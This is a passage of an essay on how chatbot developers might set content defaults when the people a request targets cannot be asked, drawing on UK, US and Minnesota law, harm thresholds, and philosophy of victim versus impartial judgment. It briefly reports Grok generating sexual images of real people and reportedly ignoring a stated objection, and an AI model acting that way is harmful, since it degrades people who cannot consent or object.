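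In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) also warned other technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

Other governments acted sooner. According to *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, India formally demanded that X stop the spread of sexually explicit AI content, French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether. A block protects people who will never know that someone wanted to undress them in an image, but it also stops everyone else from using the chatbot.

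In May 2026 Minnesota passed a law that forbids the owners of websites, apps and other services from letting users "nudify" an image. The law applies before any image exists and doesn't depend on a complaint. xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. Mike Masnick, the editor of the technology blog Techdirt, wrote in July that he had no sympathy for nudification apps or for Grok's part in the scandal, but he agreed that the law was far too broad. Lawmakers have to define in advance what such a law forbids, and they can define it badly.

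The UK Act has a different gap. According to the law firm Katten, the Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Such a chatbot could be outside the Act if it wrote Colin's roast in a private conversation. If the office worker then shared the roast on a social media platform, the law would treat it like any other user's post.

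### Setting a default in advance

A chatbot usually can't ask the person a request is about, so its developer has to decide beforehand what the chatbot will do when that person's view is unknown. Platform rules are a useful guide to content the chatbot should always refuse. If Meta removes demeaning sexual images of real people without waiting for a complaint, a developer has even more reason not to generate them, since refusing prevents the images from existing.

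Platform rules are less useful as a guide to what a chatbot should allow. Meta can leave up a remark about someone's character partly because that person can report it later and have it removed. Someone who hears the same remark in a chatbot-written speech at his leaving party can't have it removed. A developer who copied Meta's lenient treatment of such remarks would be leaving out the protection that reporting gives the target.

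The missing complaint affects how cautious a chatbot should be. Suppose again that *c*_miss is the cost of allowing harmful content and *c*_over is the cost of blocking harmless content. If reports from targets undo a share *u* of the harm on average, allowing harmful content costs only (1 − *u*) × *c*_miss. The company should then block content when the probability of harm is above

*p*\* = *c*_over/(*c*_over + (1 − *u*) × *c*_miss)

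If missing harm is three times as bad as over-blocking and reports undo two thirds of it (*u* = 2/3), the threshold is 0.5. Without reports, *u* is 0 and the threshold falls to 0.25. So a platform could reasonably leave up a joke with a 40% chance of hurting its target, while a chatbot with the same values should decline to write it. On a platform, *u* is also close to 0 for content that spreads quickly or that few targets find.

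For requests in between, a chatbot can at least ask the user about the target, for example whether Colin jokes about his wheelchair himself. Instagram's warning that a comment someone is about to post may be bullying is slightly similar. Davis and Bhattacharyya reported that users edited or deleted the comment about half the time. That figure doesn't show whether the edited comments were kinder, and people who ask a chatbot for a roast may be harder to dissuade.

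The user's answer is still only a prediction of what Colin would say, and the chatbot can't check it. A developer could allow wheelchair jokes when the user says that Colin makes them too, and otherwise limit the chatbot to jokes about his spreadsheets. That would respect a stated objection, which Grok reportedly did not do, but a user who wanted to humiliate Colin could lie. The user's word isn't enough for sexual images of real people, where a lie could do much more damage.

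## Arguments about whose perspective should decide

A developer can measure how wheelchair users, crowd workers and party guests rate a joke about Colin's wheelchair, but no measurement shows whose rating should set the rule. Philosophers, lawyers and health economists argued over versions of this choice long before chatbots existed. Some would let the targets decide, some would leave it to impartial observers, and others prefer an imaginary judge designed to avoid the faults of both.

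### The case for targets

Matsuda (1989), in *Public Response to Racist Speech*, argued that US law should punish a narrow class of racist messages and should look to the targeted groups to learn whether the harm is real. Part of the argument is about knowledge:

1. To judge how harmful a message is, one has to know what usually comes before and after it.
2. Members of the targeted group tend to know this better than other people do.
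3. So their judgment of the harm deserves more trust.

Matsuda supports the second premise with cases in which officials dismissed as jokes what targets saw as threats. In Eureka, California, a Hmong family twice found tall crosses burning on their lawn, and the local police called it "a prank". Jewish, Black and Asian American newspapers regularly reported such attacks, but the mainstream press often ignored them, so its readers had little reason to see a pattern. At the University of Maryland, four-fifths of Black students had heard of racist incidents, compared with a third of white students.

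Philosophers call the general idea standpoint theory. Its defenders hold that people in a subordinate position can learn things about a society that those above them have no need to notice. Many add that this takes reflection, so belonging to a group doesn't guarantee it. Matsuda likewise relies on "informed members of these victim communities". A company that asks a wheelchair user about disability jokes may learn less than it hopes if that person has never thought much about them.

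Matsuda also argues that when a society tolerates hate speech, the burden falls on the targets and not on most other people. She calls this tolerance "a psychic tax imposed on those least able to pay". If the people who bear the burden of a policy have a special claim to be heard, targets have that claim.

But having a claim to be heard doesn't give victims and bystanders the right to decide. A pedestrian may have had the best view of a crash, and suffered most from it, without being the right person to sentence the driver. Refusals also have downsides, which fall on users. Bennett (2016), in *The Harm in Hate Speech*, argues that later supporters of hate speech laws took for granted harms that earlier scholars had only postulated. Researchers can answer Bennett by checking targets' reports against other evidence, such as whether people leave a job or a website after abuse.

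Matsuda's proposal partly answers the worry about burdening speakers. It covers a message only if it asserts racial inferiority, attacks a historically oppressed group, and is persecutorial, hateful and degrading. Satire would stay legal, as would stereotypes without persecutorial language, and people could respond with criticism or a boycott. Even if the test covered disability, which it doesn't, Colin's roast would still be allowed. A policy can therefore trust targets about harm and still ban very little.

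A chatbot's refusal is more like a boycott than a prosecution, which suggests that a company may refuse to produce some content that a state should not punish. This is less clear if a few companies supply most chatbots.

### The case for impartial observers

The opposing argument starts from the maxim that nobody should judge their own case. Injured people tend to give their injury too much weight, and the people who injured them tend to give it too little. A rule has to be fair to both, so someone with no stake should make it.

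In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argued that resentment is proper only at a level that an impartial spectator could share. This spectator imagines himself in the injured person's situation and sympathises, but never feels the injury as keenly as that person does. A crowd worker who spends ten seconds on a joke is impartial, but has little time to imagine the injured person's situation, as Smith's standard requires.

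Letting observers decide can also protect speakers and users. If a target's objection were enough to block a text, politicians could stop chatbots from writing satire about them. A chatbot might also refuse to help an employee write a truthful complaint about a bullying manager, because the complaint would humiliate the manager.

In keeping with the maxim, US courts restrict what lawyers may ask jurors to imagine. In *Caudle v. District of Columbia* (Henderson, 2013), five Washington police officers said their employer had retaliated against them for complaining of discrimination. Their lawyer asked jurors whether they would "hesitate to speak up" in the officers' position, and later told them to "put yourselves in the plaintiffs' shoes". The jury awarded four of the officers a total of $900,000. The appeals court ordered a new trial, partly because such "golden rule" arguments encourage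 jurors to decide from personal interest and bias instead of evidence.

Every federal appeals court that had considered whether to allow golden rule arguments about damages, meaning how much money the victim should get, had banned them. The courts disagreed about liability, meaning whether the defendant is responsible at all. At least four allowed golden rule arguments about liability, while Henderson's court joined the Third Circuit in banning them. In 2018 the Second Circuit again declined to extend its ban to liability, according to the Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2018).

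A company that tells raters to "imagine this was aimed at you" is giving the instruction that these courts forbid. Rating harm from 1 to 7 is more like setting damages than deciding liability, because raters judge how much harm there is, and the courts agree that the instruction is forbidden for damages. However, courts can do without it because the real victim has usually testified. Most companies have no testimony from the target, so if they drop the instruction, they may have nothing that represents the target's perspective.

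Observers who have no stake are also hard to find. Bystanders' ratings of deepfakes and insults vary with their gender and politics, and a man who enjoys crude jokes has an interest in keeping them available. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explores one possible remedy, withholding information that could bias a decision. For example, a company could hide the target's race from raters to avoid the lower harm ratings that US participants gave when a deepfake showed a Black woman. It can't do this when the insult is about race. A mixed panel is more practical, since its members' biases may partly cancel out, but somebody has to decide who is on it.

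### The "reasonable woman"

Henderson objected to asking how each juror would feel, but accepted a legal test based on what would deter a "reasonable employee". Under that test, the judge imagines a sensible person in the victim's position instead of consulting the victim or an onlooker.

The best-known version of the argument for judging harm from the victim's perspective comes from *Ellison v. Brady*, a 1991 decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Kerry Ellison and Sterling Gray both worked for the US tax service in California. According to Abdel Aziz in *Ellison v. Brady*, Gray repeatedly asked Ellison out, gave her a note saying he had cried over her, followed her out of the building, and wrote to her while she was away for training. The trial judge thought this too trivial to count as harassment. The appeals court disagreed and asked how a reasonable woman would see it.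 It reasoned that because women are more often victims of sexual violence, they may see a threat where a man sees clumsy courtship.

Like Matsuda, the court assumed that people in the target's position notice things others miss. It also shared Smith's wish for a check on unusual sensitivity, so that employers would not have to satisfy every complaint. The "reasonable woman" test makes sense if women and men judge harassment differently and judges can tell what a reasonable woman would think.

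The first condition holds only weakly. Rotundo, Nguyen and Sackett (2001), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Gender Differences in Perceptions of Sexual Harassment*, pooled 62 studies with 33,164 participants and found that women called more behaviour harassment than men did, by 0.30 standard deviations. They point out that the courts had adopted the test without conclusive evidence about the size of this gap. Blumenthal's earlier review, *The reasonable woman standard* (1998), estimated the gap at 0.35 standard deviations. *Gender and the definition of sexual harassment*, which covers 79 studies, reports a correlation of 0.16, or about 0.33 standard deviations. These reviews draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be.

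*An updated examination of gender differences in sexual harassment perception* (2024) found a gap of 0.33 between men's and women's judgments across 72 samples. A comparison with two older studies suggested that both men and women now count more behaviour as harassment, but that the gap between them is about the same size.

If men's and women's ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.33 standard deviations means that when 50% of men would call an incident harassment, about 63% of women would. When only 20% of men would, about 30% of women would. Changing the standard from "reasonable man" to "reasonable woman" should therefore reverse the majority view only in fairly close cases. Rotundo and colleagues found larger differences for derogatory attitudes and pressure to go on dates than for sexual coercion, so the choice of standard matters most for ambiguous behaviour like Gray's.

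These figures describe labels rather than court verdicts. In federal trial court decisions, Perry, Kulik and Bourhis (2004) found only a weak relationship between following a reasonable-woman precedent and a win for the plaintiff. Two years after *Ellison*, the US Supreme Court required that a workplace seem abusive both to the victim and to a reasonable person, which makes the victim's view necessary but not sufficient.

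The second condition is more troublesome. Some feminist lawyers objected that a judge deciding what is "reasonable" between men and women will fall back on existing habits. One reply was to let experts tell the court how different people respond to harassment. Expert evidence helps if women mostly agree, but a test based on one "reasonable woman" hides their differences. A rubric based on how "a reasonable wheelchair user" would take a compliment about being inspiring would have the same problem, because disabled annotators in *DisaBench* barely agreed about pity.

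### Behind a veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose the rules for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, race, abilities or moral beliefs. They would be impartial because they couldn't shape the rules in their own favour, so whatever they chose should be fair. Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), suggested choosing principles for AI this way, because people who disagree about morality might still accept the procedure.

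In the roast example, the chooser might turn out to be Colin, the office worker or one of the guests. Rawls thought that people in such a position would protect whoever ends up worst off. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise average well-being. His reason, as summarised in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), was that any one person is unlikely to end up in the worst position.

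Suppose there are 40 guests. These numbers are invented:

| Roast | Each guest | Colin | Average of all 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With wheelchair jokes | +2 | −10 | +1.7 |
| With spreadsheet jokes | +1 | +1 | +1.0 |

Harsanyi's chooser picks the wheelchair jokes and Rawls's picks the spreadsheets.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, tested which principles people choose for an AI assistant. Across five studies, 2,508 people played a game in which four players harvested trees from fields of unequal richness with the assistant's help. The other three players were bots. Each participant chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible. Some chose before they learned which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

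In the first study, people behind the veil had 9.3 times the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged. The next three studies found smaller effects, with odds ratios of 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5. The fifth replaced the descriptions of the two rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no reliable effect, so the wording evidently mattered.

The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same rule again. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and now stood to lose by it, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. Most people who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to lose by it abandoned their choice. Only 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept it, as did 33% of the others. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness in explaining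 their choice accounted for about half of the variation in choices, and their attitude to risk for about 7%.

These results favour Rawls's prediction over Harsanyi's. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence can't settle the moral question. They also offered participants only two rules, with no compromise between them, and the studies were about sharing out an assistant's help, not about harmful content.

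Everyone in the game could see how many trees each player would get, but no such chart exists for jokes. If Colin loses 50 points from the wheelchair jokes instead of 10, the average falls to about 0.7, and Harsanyi's chooser also switches to spreadsheets. The veil can help people decide how to weigh Colin's loss against the guests' fun, but they need information from targets to know how large his loss is.

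*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) calls the veil "a purely imaginary condition". A rater can't forget whether they use a wheelchair, and people are poor at imagining how it feels to be a target. Whoever sets up the exercise decides which positions a rater might occupy. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* observes that people behind the veil rarely consider that they might turn out to be a cow. A company could likewise list the user and the target but leave out the target's children.

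### Patients, the public and the value of health

Health economists have the longest-running version of this dispute. To compare treatments, they use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY:

QALYs = years of life × value of the person's state of health

where full health has a value of 1 and death a value of 0. Someone has to supply the values in between. Researchers can ask patients about their own condition, or read descriptions of it to members of the public.

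The public usually gives lower values than patients do, and *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes* notes signs that the gap is larger for worse states. In an often-quoted example from the 1970s, members of the public valued life on kidney dialysis at 0.39, and dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. The choice between them doesn't help or hurt patients consistently. Consider two treatments, each of which affects ten years of life:

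| Treatment | QALYs gained, public's value | QALYs gained, patients' value |
|---|---|---|
| Restores a dialysis patient to full health | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| Keeps a patient alive on dialysis who would otherwise die | 3.9 | 5.6 |

The public's gloomier view makes a cure look more worthwhile but the lives of people who can't be cured look less worth saving. Outsiders who overestimate how much disabled people suffer from jokes may similarly support protective rules while thinking that disabled people have bad lives.

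In *Whom should we ask*, Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) reviewed the arguments in 82 articles about whether to use patients' or the public's values. Supporters of patients' values say that patients know what the illness is like, and that healthy people dwell on its worst features and forget how people adapt. Supporters of the public's values reply that patients may be in denial, may have lowered their expectations, or may no longer remember full health. They also say that taxpayers fund the treatments and that patients have a vested interest.

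Both sides appeal to the veil of ignorance. In 1996 an American expert group, the Washington Panel, used it to support the public's values, because people who don't know their own future health have no vested interest. Gandjour (2010) used Harsanyi's version to support patients' values. Similarly, the veil left open whose estimate of the harm to use for the roast.

Helgesson and colleagues conclude that many of these arguments address the wrong question. Taxpayers may have a right to decide how their money is spent, but this doesn't make them good judges of what dialysis is like. On accuracy alone, the researchers favour patients, though not conclusively. They also find little support for the worry about vested interests, because patients often rate their health higher than the public does, which makes a cure for them look less valuable. Similarly, some in-group raters are more lenient than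 outsiders, which is evidence that targets don't always exaggerate their injuries.

The Washington Panel and NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England and Wales, both recommended using the general public's preferences to allocate resources. Most national guidelines do the same, for reasons of democratic legitimacy. Sweden's pricing agency, the TLV, is an exception and prefers values from people who have the condition. Under the majority approach, patients still describe their health in a questionnaire, and the public's values are used to convert that description into a number.

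The dispute also concerns targets who have grown used to abuse. People can adapt in admirable ways, as when a paralysed cyclist takes up a wheelchair sport, but they can also become resigned. The literature on health compares resigned people to a "happy slave", whose contentment doesn't justify slavery. If a wheelchair user no longer minds wheelchair jokes, their rating won't show whether the reason is admirable adaptation or resignation.

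Using patients' own ratings of health also raises a fairness problem. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* reports that older people with back pain rated the same state of health lower than younger people did, so treating older people would appear to do more good. A content policy based on reported distress would raise the same problem, because people who are used to abuse may report less distress, and protecting them would then appear to do less good.

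### Harm to standing and offence

One way to protect people who have stopped minding is to stop measuring harm by their feelings. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that the law should protect people's dignity but not shield them from offence, meaning hurt or angry reactions. He used "dignity" to mean a person's standing as an equal member of society, who can expect to use shops, streets and schools like anyone else. A poster saying that Muslims should leave town attacks that standing even if a particular Muslim only laughs at it.

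If Waldron is right, a rating of how upset a target felt measures the wrong thing. Bystanders also matter more as witnesses, because a person's standing depends partly on how others are prepared to treat them. Colin can say whether he laughed, but his colleagues' later behaviour would show whether they learned from the roast that they needn't take him seriously.

The distinction is hard to apply. Learning that their neighbours consider them inferior usually upsets people, so the two harms tend to occur together. Standing is also difficult to measure, and a company might call any joke it dislikes an attack on someone's standing. Waldron had lasting, public messages in mind, and a single roast at a private party seems too small to change anyone's place in society. A chatbot that wrote demeaning jokes about disabled people for millions of users would be closer to what Waldron had in mind, even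 if each joke were trivial.

### Dividing the work

Content rules could follow a compromise based on the usual practice in health economics. The people targeted by content would identify and describe its harms, a broader public would weigh those harms against the interests of users and speakers, and raters or models would apply the resulting rule consistently, regardless of their own judgments about it.

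For the roast, wheelchair users might explain that "you're an inspiration" implies low expectations, and that a joke about speeding in the corridor is fine from a friend. A varied public panel would hear from them and from people who write and enjoy roasts, then decide what a chatbot should do by default. The decision would go into a rubric. This arrangement gives targets authority over what they know best without making them judges in their own case. Raters also would not have to combine a personal reaction, a policy judgment and a reading of the rules in a single score.

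But the first two stages are hard to separate. Someone who calls a remark "humiliating" instead of "annoying" has already given it some weight. The public can also misjudge a harm after hearing it described, as healthy people misjudge illness. Panel members who can question targets should do better than those who only read a summary, since people learn more about others by asking than by imagining.

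A public panel may also be prejudiced. The review by Helgesson and colleagues includes the argument that healthy people's values may reflect bias against disabled people. Some protections should therefore not depend on a vote, and Waldron's idea of equal standing could help define them. But somebody has to write that definition, and for a chatbot with users all over the world, it isn't clear who the public is, so in practice the company's staff will probably do much of the weighing.

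Disagreement among targets causes different problems depending on whether they disagree about the harm or about how to weigh it. Matsuda describes Jewish civil libertarians who defended the free speech of Nazis because they thought minorities needed a strong right to protest. The division of labour can handle this kind of disagreement, because they could agree with other Jews about the harm and still weigh it differently. But disabled people also disagree about whether praise for being "an inspiration" demeans them, which is a disagreement about the harm itself. Averaging their answers would give a rating of moderate harm that few of them would agree with. A developer could report both views to the panel, but the chatbot still needs one default, and some of the people it is meant to protect will think that default is wrong.

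The scheme works worst when each side claims to be the victim. Matsuda would exempt angry attacks on a dominant group by members of an oppressed one, but is inclined to prohibit speech in which one oppressed group calls another inferior. Matsuda would look at wealth, mobility, comfort, health and survival to tell which groups are oppressed. The parties to a conflict often dispute these facts, and a group can be dominant in one country and persecuted in another.

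Suppose that people on opposite sides of a war each ask a chatbot for a poem that mourns their dead and curses the enemy. Each side will call the other's poem harmful and defend its own as a response to harm. A developer who consults only one side has decided the dispute in that side's favour. The developer could instead apply the same rule to both, allowing grief and anger but refusing to call any people subhuman. Matsuda would object that equal treatment of unequal groups tends to favour the stronger one. A defender of the impartial spectator would answer that if the rule depends on who is speaking, half the users will think the developer is taking sides.
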